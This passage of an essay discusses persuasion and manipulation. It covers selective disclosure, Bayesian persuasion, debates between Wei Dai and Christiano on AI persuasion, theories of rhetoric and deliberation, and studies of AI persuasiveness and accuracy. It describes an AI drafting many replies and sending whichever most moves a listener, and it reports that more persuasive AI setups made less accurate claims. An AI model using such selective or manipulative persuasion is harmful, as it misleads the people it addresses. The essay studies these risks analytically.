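The same arithmetic applies if Alice knows that there are ten studies but not how the sender chose the four she received. The sender may have picked four at random and reported whatever those studies found, as an honest adviser might, or may have read all ten and hidden the unfavourable ones. Her conclusion depends on how suspicious she was of the sender beforehand.

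| Chance Alice gave beforehand that the sender hides unfavourable studies | Her probability that the claim is true, after the message |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 20% |

The message does little to resolve Alice's suspicion. If she began at 50 per cent, reading it raises her estimate that the sender is hiding something only to 58 per cent. This puts the honest adviser at a disadvantage, because her fairly chosen studies should bring Alice to 94 per cent but leave her at 51. Two neighbours who differ only in how far they trust Bob can also read the same true message and move in opposite directions, one up to 84 per cent and the other down to 26, without either reasoning badly.

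### When silence counts against the speaker

Economists have studied this problem mostly by looking at sellers. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime, including fuel. A sensible buyer will wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that this kind of scepticism can force a seller to reveal everything. For example, a furnace seller might have a certificate rating the furnace from 1 to 10, which he can show or withhold but cannot forge. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's furnace was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show the certificate. The remaining silent sellers would then have ratings of 1 to 5, averaging 3. Once buyers realised this, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates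 too. The process continues until only a seller with a 1 has any reason to stay silent, so buyers can infer his rating as well. Buyers can thus learn the full truth from self-interested sellers by assuming the worst about anything they withhold.

The listener who knew about all ten studies was using this strategy. It depends on several conditions, and most ordinary conversations fail at least one. The listener has to know that the speaker has the information and which conclusion he wants her to reach. She must be able to verify what he discloses, and disclosing it must be easy for him. When a seller might not have tested his furnace, one with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for a seller who has no result.

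People also have to be as sceptical as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Those who expected receivers to be too trusting withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

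That advice works for furnace ratings and registered medical trials, where someone can say how many results there should be. It is harder to follow when Bob argues about what a town owes its shopkeepers. Nobody knows how many good arguments that question has, so Alice can't count the ones he left out.

### The prosecutor who hides nothing

A rule that made Bob disclose everything would not stop him from steering Alice if he could choose what information to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether the defendant is guilty or not. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must by law report the full result, and the judge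 knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

In the model, a judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones. Without an investigation, she acquits them all, because each is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation, which implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the model assumes that the judge convicts when the odds are even. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, and acquits the other 40, certain that they are innocent.

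Bayes's law, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, requires only that the judge's beliefs across all defendants average to her starting belief. Sixty defendants at 50 per cent and forty at zero average 30 per cent, where she started, so the prosecutor obeys the law. He gains because she must decide yes or no. He loses nothing by making her surer that someone is innocent if she would have acquitted that person anyway, and making her more than 50 per cent sure of guilt would waste evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain this way whenever the receiver would not already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs would not change her action.

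The judge never holds a false belief. She is also no worse off than before, since she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence. A listener who knows the speaker's method and reasons correctly can't lose on average by listening, because she could always ignore him. The harm falls on the 30 innocent people she convicts. Bob could attempt something similar by commissioning a survey that reports every real loss of trade but often reports one that didn't happen. Alice could read the whole survey, know why he designed it that way, and still vote as he wanted.

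The prosecutor's case therefore goes further than the argument about Bob and the planner. Alice couldn't see the sender's selection or his motive, but the judge sees both and the prosecutor steers her anyway. He can do so only because she knows he is bound by the method he announced. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes that he can't distort or conceal a result once he has it.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes that assumption. In its example, a firm reads a central bank's report and decides how much to invest, without knowing whether the bank followed its official method or published what the country's leader wanted. If the bank is fully independent, the official method that best serves the leader reports good conditions three times in four when they are good and one time in four when they are bad. When good and bad conditions are equally likely, a favourable report means a 75 per cent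 chance that conditions are good. If the leader instead dictates half the reports and always makes them favourable, while the official method stays the same, that chance falls to 58 per cent. The bank's honest reports lose value along with the dictated ones, just as the planner's did.

### Wei Dai's conclusion about deliberation

Wei Dai worries about a world in which anyone can give an AI any conclusion, including a moral one, and have it select the arguments that would most convince a target audience. In that world, nobody could join a discussion without risking their values.

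In an exchange with Dai, Christiano described a simple version of the attack, in which the attacker's AI drafts a few things that a person might plausibly say and sends whichever one will move the listener furthest towards the conclusion the attacker wants. An honest person could have written any of the messages, but over a long conversation the small errors add up. The unsent drafts correspond to Bob's six missing studies, and Alice has no catalogue in which to look for them.

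Dai concludes that strong persuasion could block deliberation everywhere except in small communities whose members trust each other. In the table of Alice's suspicions, four studies take her from 50 to 84 per cent in a group where she suspects one speaker in ten, but only to 51 among strangers, half of whom she suspects. Deliberation can therefore fail even if nobody fools her, because she protects herself by learning almost nothing. People in that position might stop weighing arguments and go by whether the speaker seems to be on their side. In the worst case that *Risks from AI persuasion* describes, effective persuasion leaves isolated ideological groups that are bad at cooperating.

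Dai also considered an automatic filter, in which Christiano's AI would predict what Dai would say if nobody had tampered with his mind, and treat anything unusual as a sign of an attack. But people who think hard sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways. If Dai did so, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano could get him blocked. Moral and philosophical progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would say. If the filters were poor, people might be unable to improve them together, because any proposed improvement could be part of an attack.

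A researcher who debated Dai put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of the risk he assigned to misaligned AI. He thought such a catastrophe would require people to choose to use AI for persuasion, defences to lag behind, and the harm to be extreme. Dai thought misalignment was only one to five times as risky as persuasion. The researcher called his inputs "very fake numbers", and Dai offered no calculation.

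*Risks from AI persuasion* also mentions an evolutionary reason for doubt. People have always lived among others who wanted to exploit them, so there shouldn't be easy ways for someone they don't trust to manipulate them. But this offers less protection against a source they have good reason to trust. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman, because believing the AI would be in the user's interest nearly all the time. The danger is that she wouldn't notice, or wouldn't pursue, the occasions when something was wrong.

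### Checking what the speaker left out

Alice doesn't have to rely on the message alone. Her AI could search for studies of street closures, find all ten and tell her that Bob had sent only the four that suited him. This works well for public evidence, and it takes less effort with AI than it used to. It works less well for facts that only Bob has, such as the bakery's accounts.

Christiano makes the more ambitious claim that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If Bob's AI can predict that a message will move Alice for reasons she would reject on reflection, an equally capable AI on her side can predict this too. Alice's AI can then explain the likely error or treat her opinion as weaker evidence of what she would conclude after better deliberation. It doesn't need to guess Bob's motives, because it examines the effect his message will have.

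But Christiano concedes part of Dai's point. When a remark pushes Alice towards some conclusion, her AI may be unable to tell whether the attacker picked it for that effect or whether honest reasoning leads there, since it can't see the drafts the attacker didn't send. He expects a pattern to show after several such remarks, and he thinks the problem arises mainly when the right answer depends on things that other people know and Alice and her AI don't. Dai replies that Alice and her AI might both accept a false philosophical claim, unless somebody first works out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy. Christiano seems to have the better case on whether closures hurt shops, because Alice can eventually compare the claim with the shops' takings. Dai's worry is harder to answer on moral questions, where there may be no such check.

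Another way to look for a pattern is to measure an AI system's influence on many people at once. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a comparison with deliberative polls. In these polls, participants rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with people who may disagree, question a panel of experts, and then rate the proposals again. Assuming their opinions change mostly for good reasons, these changes can serve as a benchmark for those an AI produces. The comparison could reveal whether a system consistently pushes people toward views that balanced discussion would not, but not whether Bob misled Alice in a particular conversation.

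### Relying on reputation

If Alice later finds the six missing studies, she will trust Bob less, and he will have to live with that because they live on the same street. Christiano imagines a more formal penalty, in which people who want his attention put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm that he would recognise on reflection. Attackers would then lose money even if defenders caught them only sometimes or after the fact.

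Governments already depend on reputation when they take advice from experts, who often exaggerate the dangers in their own field. Politicians sometimes trust these experts too much and sometimes too little, but democracies have survived these mistakes. That record is reassuring about AI advisers as long as they are not much more persuasive than human ones.

Reputation protects against manipulation when the truth comes out and the speaker will need people's trust again. Losing that trust may not matter to a stranger with a new account, or to a speaker who has been honest for years while waiting for one crucial vote. In Dai's main example, an AI spends a long time leading someone towards a moral theory, and events may never prove the theory wrong. Honest people can also repeat what someone else's AI has persuaded them to believe, so even if Alice is right to trust Bob's character, she might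 be wrong to trust his argument.

### Hearing the other side

Alice doesn't need to know how many studies exist if someone who wants the street closed has read them too, because that person gains by showing her the six that Bob left out. Once she has seen all ten, she arrives at 20 per cent even if she takes everything at face value, so Bob's rival can make up for her lack of scepticism.

The prosecutor would also do worse against an opponent. A defence lawyer who could order further tests would want them for all 60 defendants facing conviction, because those clients have nothing to lose from more evidence. If the tests could establish the truth, the 30 innocent defendants would go free.

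Rivals reveal more only if they want different things. A second baker who also wanted the street open would have the same reason as Bob to keep quiet about the six studies. An opponent must also have access to the evidence, and Alice must have time to hear both Bob and the opponent. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the effects of selective disclosure depend on how much senders compete and whether receivers are wary of them.

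An AI could argue the other side when no human does. The researcher who debated Dai suggested that the AI might tell Alice a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read the one she received. Dai objected that bad counterarguments can convince people as well as good ones, so the AI could attach this warning to nearly every letter. Reading the AI's counterarguments might not be safe either, and Alice's friends might stop sending her their ideas for fear that her AI would talk her out of them.

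His objection is weaker when the evidence is a fixed set of studies, because Bob's four and his opponent's six together make up the whole record. There is no comparable complete set of arguments. If each side can generate as many as it likes and send the most effective, Alice may end up agreeing with whichever side has the stronger AI.

A rival may not appear even where one would help. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that free speech and diverse participants are not enough to ensure that opposing views confront each other, and that someone should arrange the confrontation. In Alice's town, the chair of the public meeting could ask who has read the studies and disagrees with Bob, then give that person as much time to speak as Bob had.

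## The view that people trying to win are part of good public reasoning

The neighbour who answers Bob at the public meeting will probably want to win as much as he does. That is a good reason to call on her, because someone with nothing at stake might never have read the six studies he left out. Defenders of public contest think much of political life works this way. They accept that people manipulate each other and that this does harm, but they doubt that a town would reason better if it excluded everyone who was trying to win from the discussion.

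### Aiming at understanding and aiming at success

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the best-known version of the separation they reject. He distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* explains the difference in terms of why the other person cooperates. If Bob wins Alice's vote to keep a street open by offering her free bread, or by threatening to stop speaking to her, she cooperates because of what she gains or avoids. If he acts communicatively, she votes with him because they have both come to think that keeping the street open is reasonable.

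A speaker who acts communicatively vouches that what he says is true, that it is right or appropriate, and that he is sincere. Alice can challenge any of these claims, and he should be able to give her reasons. Habermas thought that people rely on such guarantees whenever they talk, and that strategic talk is "parasitic" on them. Bob's four studies persuade Alice because she thinks he is telling her what the research found, when he is trying to collect votes.

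Habermas accepted strategic action in markets and bureaucracies, where everyone knows that the others are pursuing their own success. He objected when money and power took over parts of life that depend on mutual understanding, as when market strategies govern a university. By that standard, Bob could compete as hard as he liked for customers but would have to argue in good faith at the meeting. This is close to Christiano's hope that people can keep competing without letting the results determine their conclusions.

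Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action is less strict than it looks. He once wrote that in communicative action people pursue only mutual understanding. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this too strong and favors his later wording, which lets speakers pursue further goals through the understanding they reach, provided they seek that understanding without reservation. Bob can then want very much to win and still act communicatively, as long as he hides nothing about his purpose and wants Alice's agreement only if his reasons convince her. Critics add that strategic speakers need not be selfish or incapable of lasting cooperation. Most commentators think Habermas failed to prove that strategic action derives from communicative action, though some still find the distinction useful.

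Habermas made room for competition in his later work. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022), he describes public opinions that compete over issues, goals and policies. Parties, interest groups and PR agencies supply much of the material, and he relied on journalists to sift it. He considers a democratic decision legitimate when everyone it may affect can take part as an equal and the proposals have first been tested in deliberation, with arguments for and against. According to *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, a commentary on this work, the combativeness of political disputes supports the idea that citizens learn by arguing with each other. In *Re-reading Habermas's Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere against the grain*, Pfau notes that Habermas originally found his ideal of public discussion in eighteenth-century English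 politics, which fell far short of it.

The remaining dispute is whether each speaker has to aim at understanding or whether a town can reach it through speakers who mostly want to win.

### The defence of rhetoric

Aristotle gave several reasons for learning to persuade. He thought that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side have only themselves to blame. Some audiences can't follow a lesson even from someone with exact knowledge, so a speaker has to start from ideas they already hold. A speaker should also be able to argue both sides of a question, because this helps him see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly.

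Aristotle supported the first of these reasons by saying that people have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true. If he is right, an honest person who refuses to learn rhetoric leaves the truth badly defended for no benefit, but if he is wrong, rhetoric helps whichever side is better at it. The introduction to a translation, *Aristotle On Rhetoric* (2025), credits him as perhaps the first to recognise clearly that rhetoric is morally neutral, and points to the good it did for American independence and for the rights of women and minorities. Those examples show that rhetoric can serve justice, but someone could list just as many where it served injustice. Aristotle disliked speakers who worked on a juror's anger or pity, and compared this to bending a carpenter's ruler before using it.

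John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people must hear the other side's arguments from those who believe them and do their utmost for them, not just from their own teachers. If Alice's friends summarised the case for keeping the street open, they would probably leave out the points that were hardest to answer. Mill's argument supports hearing from sincere opponents such as Bob. It less clearly supports hearing from a hired consultant, or an AI that would argue either side on request, though they might find better arguments than Bob could.

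In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), the political theorist Bryan Garsten traces the modern distrust of rhetoric to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, who feared what orators could do to a divided public and wanted citizens to defer to some shared authority instead of relying on their own judgment. Garsten thinks people often judge better when a speaker addresses them as they are, with their particular opinions, loyalties and feelings. Someone who wants to persuade Alice must find out what she cares about and leave the decision to her. Garsten recognises that such a speaker may end up manipulating listeners, or pandering to them by telling them what they want to hear. His defence fits Bob's remark about the primary school better than it fits Alice's remark that the neighbours Bob likes will vote yes, because Alice addresses Bob as he is but gives him very little to judge.

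Other theorists judge rhetoric by its effect on public discussion. Simone Chambers, in *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* (2009), favours rhetoric that makes an audience think about the merits of a proposal over rhetoric that aims first at winning support. *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), by Jane Mansbridge and colleagues, goes further and would judge a partisan speech or a protest partly by what it contributes to a whole system of meetings, newspapers, courts and legislatures. For example, a one-sided leaflet may be poor deliberation but still make a council look at a danger it had ignored.

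This approach avoids some of the difficulty of judging messages one at a time. Townspeople don't need to know whether Bob's leaflet is manipulative if they can rely on somebody to answer it. But the defence of the leaflet depends on people other than Bob. If nobody answers him, or if his readers never see the answer, the leaflet does the same harm as it would in a town with no deliberative system, and Bob can still claim to be contributing one voice among many.

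### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Aristotle's confidence in the audience has a modern counterpart in psychology. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. Humans depend on what others tell them and are vulnerable to misinformation, so they benefit from a way to accept true claims from people they don't fully trust. Mercier's 2016 review of the evidence, *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he just tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning.

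The theory predicts that people will argue badly when they are trying to convince someone. They will mostly find arguments for their own view, because arguments against it don't help them, and they won't try very hard, because it is easier to hear which objections the listener raises than to anticipate them all. It also predicts that listeners will be demanding, so that weak arguments don't fool them, but able to recognise a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike, since otherwise they would gain nothing by listening.

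If this is right, bias can be useful in a group. A passage quoted in Discover's *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?* calls this a division of cognitive labour. Each person looks for the advantages of one option and the drawbacks of the others, so nobody has to look for both in every option. Bob's search for favourable studies would then be half of a good inquiry, provided someone else searched for unfavourable ones.

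Much of the best evidence comes from puzzles. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone decide that the ball costs 10 cents and then find reasons to support that answer, although the correct answer is 5 cents. In a group, one person with the right answer nearly always convinces the others. People who were confident of the wrong answer are as likely to change their minds when they see a good argument as people who were unsure. Mercier reports that discussion improved performance on such tasks among French and Japanese students, adults in a traditional Maya community, and children as young as five. Even three-year-olds, when two characters disagreed about which way a dog had gone, tended to believe the one who said he had seen it over the one who only repeated his claim.

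Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, apply the theory to scientists, who also look for reasons to support what they already believe but can evaluate other people's reasons well. Intelligence and knowledge don't reliably remove this bias. In some of the studies Mercier reviews, the best reasoners or best-informed people were the most biased. Informing Bob better might therefore only make him a more effective advocate, so the town would still need his opponent.

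Puzzles are an easy case, because anyone who follows the argument about the ball can check it. Mercier also reports that discussion helped people detect lies, forecast events, make medical diagnoses and reach judicial decisions, but with much smaller gains than for puzzles. Experiments in which citizens discuss policy have also had largely positive results, though in some cases repeating an argument seemed to matter more than its quality. The vote on the street is harder still, because it depends partly on how much inconvenience shopkeepers should bear for other people's safety, and no researcher can mark the town's answer right or wrong.

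The theory also implies that conversation works better than broadcasting. Mercier contrasts messages in favour of flu vaccination, which largely failed, with discussions with experts, which significantly increased support. He argues that when listeners can't put their objections to the speaker, those objections go unanswered, and the listeners may end up more certain than before. If so, Bob and his opponent would do more good by arguing in front of the town than by each delivering leaflets.

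Critics have attacked the theory from opposite directions. Scientific American's *Winning Argument* describes finding it crushingly obvious at first and later coming to see it as trite but useful. The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that it was too narrow, since reasoning is for thinking and not just for arguing. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran suggested that reasoning has the structure of a dialogue but that its function is to help people deliberate. The town needs to know whether people judge arguments more fairly than they produce them, and it can leave this dispute about origins to the psychologists.

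The evidence that listeners judge arguments fairly is weaker than the evidence that speakers are biased. Mercier says that how people evaluate arguments is harder to measure than how they produce them. When people hear a good argument and don't change their minds, he thinks they judge it fairly and then invent counterarguments to justify keeping their view. But they might instead have judged it unfairly from the start, and an observer would see the same result either way. Mercier lists as an open question whether a listener's existing beliefs, or her trust in the speaker, bias her when she first hears an argument.

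He also argues that contest helps only when people disagree and share some incentive. People who already agree pile up arguments for their view without examining it, and sometimes become more extreme. The shared incentive can be as small as everyone being better off with accurate beliefs. Alice and Bob have one because they will both live with the traffic. If a developer pays a consultant for each vote he wins, the consultant doesn't share that incentive. The theory therefore supports biased advocates who have some reason to care about the answer, but gives little reassurance about those who have none.

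### What a concession can do

Speakers who want to win often begin by agreeing with their opponent about something. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue in *Change My View* (2026) that this technique can also help people respond rationally to evidence. They start from the fact that two people can hear the same evidence, update their beliefs correctly, and end up further apart, because they have different assumptions about which sources to trust or what the evidence means. The paper's example is the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. In a poll before the hearing, 42 per cent of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22 per cent were unsure, while 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

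The paper offers a simple model in which evidence affects a conclusion only through an assumption that lies between them. Suppose Bob presents a survey of shopkeepers. If the survey is reliable, there is an 80 per cent chance that closing the street will hurt the shops, and if it is unreliable the chance is 30 per cent. Alice and Bob agree about both figures. But after reading the survey, Bob is 80 per cent sure that it is reliable and Alice only 20 per cent sure. Bob should then put the chance of harm to the shops at 70 per cent, and Alice should put it at 40:

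- Bob: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%
- Alice: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

Alice and Bob are 60 points apart on whether the survey is reliable but only 30 points apart on the chance of harm, because the survey's reliability changes that chance by 50 points. If Bob showed Alice how he chose the shopkeepers and she became 60 per cent sure the survey was reliable, she would put the chance of harm at 60 per cent and the gap would fall to 10 points. Repeating the survey's findings more loudly would not narrow it. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that conceding a point and expressing empathy can narrow this sort of gap, because they establish shared assumptions and make the speaker seem less hostile.

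They tested the idea on 3,051 debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply. Concession was the best predictor of a delta (+0.86), followed by empathy (+0.39). Directly challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37) and deflecting attention (−0.48) predicted a lower chance of a delta. Emotional appeals made no detectable difference. Replies labelled as using logic and evidence did slightly worse than others (−0.16), though the paper treats this result with caution because the label did not measure how well a reply used its evidence.

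In one debate, a poster claimed that a well-paid dull job was better than an enjoyable job with low pay. One person began a reply by saying what was wrong with his thinking, and did not persuade him. Another persuaded him by first agreeing up to a point, since moving from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make anyone happier, and then arguing that money matters less once a person is comfortable.

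This supports the defenders of rhetoric in one respect. A speaker who attends to his listener's starting point may help her use the evidence, and an AI that protected Alice by removing everything but the facts could make her reason worse. But the data don't show why concessions worked. Polite people may persuade for other reasons, concessions may come in longer and more thoughtful replies, and some topics may be easier to change minds about. The forum's users have also chosen a place where people expect to argue in good faith.

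Neither the model nor the deltas measure whether anyone moved closer to the truth. If Bob's survey was badly done, Alice's 20 per cent was the better estimate, and his concession has led her to accept a worse one. A speaker who had read the paper could learn to concede whatever made the listener less wary.

### Competition as a check on deliberation

The arguments so far are for competition within a discussion. Christiano raised the possibility that competition outside a discussion keeps it sane. He wants to decouple deliberation from competition, but part of him is afraid of succeeding. If the two were ideally decoupled, what people own would not depend on how well they deliberate. Someone who never thought seriously about how to use her resources would keep them all. A community with dysfunctional habits of thought could reach insane conclusions and then act on them with enormous wealth.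 A careless person might, given enough time, build an AI that was not aligned with him. Today such people tend to lose influence to others who are more careful or have more accurate views.

Christiano writes that he is often grateful that some bad practices will probably become obsolete, and that he finds it a bit scary to imagine only being able to wait for people to snap out of them. He doesn't think competition is a reliable safeguard or the best one. A careful group could get the same benefits by looking for choices that would make it lose to rivals, then asking whether it still endorsed them. He fears that most people wouldn't bother. On balance he still favours decoupling deliberation from competition, but he would like to keep safer kinds of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live.

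Wei Dai took this worry much further. He suggested that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition, and that few people, if any, know how to deliberate well without it. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to keep up in living standards. Without such competition, he thinks, standards of reasoning can drift like fashions in clothing, because people adopt beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. In his account, some groups happened upon standards that worked, and competition spread them. He sees nothing else that would clearly stop further drift from making the standards worse.

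Historians would want more detail than Dai gives. *A Little Late to Early Modernity* (Cato Unbound, 2009) considers a related account, in which competing elites helped to spread modern ways of thinking. It grants that rivalry gave the elites a motive but doesn't identify a method, since handing a premodern society *The Rights of Man* would not be enough to change how it thought. It also questions whether the account needs elites at all, given how much ordinary people stood to gain. These doubts don't refute Dai, but his version, a few sentences in an online discussion, also doesn't explain how people with a reason to adopt better standards managed to do so.

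Christiano replied that his view and Dai's differed mainly in degree. He pictured competition weeding out a few groups that went wrong, while Dai pictured almost everyone going wrong without it. Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He conceded that communist China might have changed course only because it had failed to solve basic practical problems, which a rich and secure society would not face. But he noted that violence and insecure property are essential to many cases of decline, and the world he had in mind would protect people from both.

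Dai pointed to decline that he could already see. People in his area's policy discussions had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen. He did not claim to have direct evidence that the decline would be permanent, since that would be hard to get without seeing the far future, but he asked what mechanism would make people give up such beliefs. The question is fair, but his examples don't show that competition would make them do so. They come from a country where parties, universities and media companies compete intensely, and Dai himself blamed some of the damage on cable news and social media, which compete for attention.

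This disagreement helps to explain why Dai and Christiano differ so much on how much of the future's value would be lost to bad deliberation. Dai guessed easily over 50 per cent, while Christiano guessed 10 per cent from avoidable failures and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Christiano thought competitive discipline might halve the first loss but would not help with most of the second, so on his numbers it would save roughly 5 per cent of the future's value. That is a lot, but it would not justify keeping deliberation tied to competition if doing so lost more value than it saved.

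Even if Dai is right about history, his argument supports some kinds of competition much more than others. War and farming test ideas against the physical world, so an army with faulty guns loses no matter what its generals believe, and a country with bad farming methods goes hungry. An advertising campaign only has to persuade an audience, so it can succeed with a false claim that people like. Dai's history therefore gives Bob's town a reason to try the closure for six months and count the accidents and the bakery's customers, but little reason to welcome more leaflets.

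Dai also raised the concern that if AI systems took over the competition for money and status, their owners might lose much of their reason to argue, because people think and speak partly to impress others, attract allies and advance their careers. Mercier and Sperber's theory makes this concern more serious, since it holds that people find arguments mainly when they have someone to convince. A town that removed every reward for winning might have fairer discussions, or its residents might stop reading the studies.

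### What the view requires

Debate can correct one-sided speakers only if the other side gets a hearing. If a speaker leaves out relevant studies, an opponent needs enough time and money to find them and enough access to the audience to report them, though the two sides don't need exactly equal speaking time. A stronger AI persuader on one side could upset that balance even if both sides told the truth.

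Listeners must also be able to judge what they hear. Mercier says that deliberation goes better when groups are not too large, members face each other and everyone takes turns. Most political persuasion happens under worse conditions, and an AI that produced arguments faster than Alice could check them would make those conditions worse. The demanding listeners the theory describes evolved among human speakers, who run out of arguments and get tired.

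Finally, better arguments must have some tendency to win, and the smaller their advantage, the more equal the two sides' reach must be. Suppose the better case persuades six of every hundred people who hear it, and the worse case four. If both reach the same number of people, the better case gains. If the worse case reaches twice as many, it persuades eight people for every six, and opinion in the town shifts toward it even though the citizens judge arguments better than chance.

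A town can find out who got to speak and whether people had time to question them. It will find it harder to tell whether the better argument won, because the winners will usually think it did. Researchers can check this more easily on questions with known answers, by testing whether the messages that persuade people are also accurate.

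## Whether what persuades people is also accurate

A message can mislead even if every claim in it is true, as with Bob's four studies. Most experiments on AI persuasion check only whether each claim is accurate, because they use political questions that have no agreed answer. A few use questions where one side is almost certainly right, and these can show whether people end up closer to the truth.

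The three views lead to different predictions. If manipulation works differently from honest persuasion, an AI that relies on evidence should persuade people of true conclusions more easily than false ones, while appeals to guilt and fear should work equally well for both. If the message alone can't show manipulation, an AI that states only truths should still be able to mislead. Defenders of public contest would expect a conversation with one biased speaker to do little to improve people's judgment, but would expect people to judge better once an opponent replies.

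### Persuading with a lot of information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect.

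Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.43 points, although many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Size mattered more. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points. The training that developers give a model after its initial training on text could matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size but differed by 3.5 points.

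One of the training methods Hackenburg and colleagues used resembles the attack that Christiano described to Dai. They trained a model to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

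The researchers also told the models which strategy to use. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw people out about their own experiences. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effect between conditions.

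Participants were responding to claims that sounded like evidence, and they had no easy way to check them during the conversation, so this result may not show that people respond to good reasons. The researchers had an AI with web access grade 466,769 claims for accuracy. Its grades agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), and it rated 81 per cent of the claims more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

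| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | From 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | Down 12.5 percentage points |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | Down 2.2 percentage points |
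| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | No significant change | Up 4.9 percentage points |

Asking GPT-4o for facts therefore made it less accurate. This could be because false claims persuade better than true ones, or because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of true ones. David Rand, who worked on the study, prefers the second explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, adding that anyone who needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones.

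The data somewhat support Rand's view. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

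Listeners can hear more accurate claims even when a smaller share of the claims is accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or roughly 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which about one was inaccurate. Someone who talked to the most persuasive AI therefore heard about three times as many accurate claims as in the average conversation, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether this left them better informed depends on which claims they remembered, and the study did not measure that.

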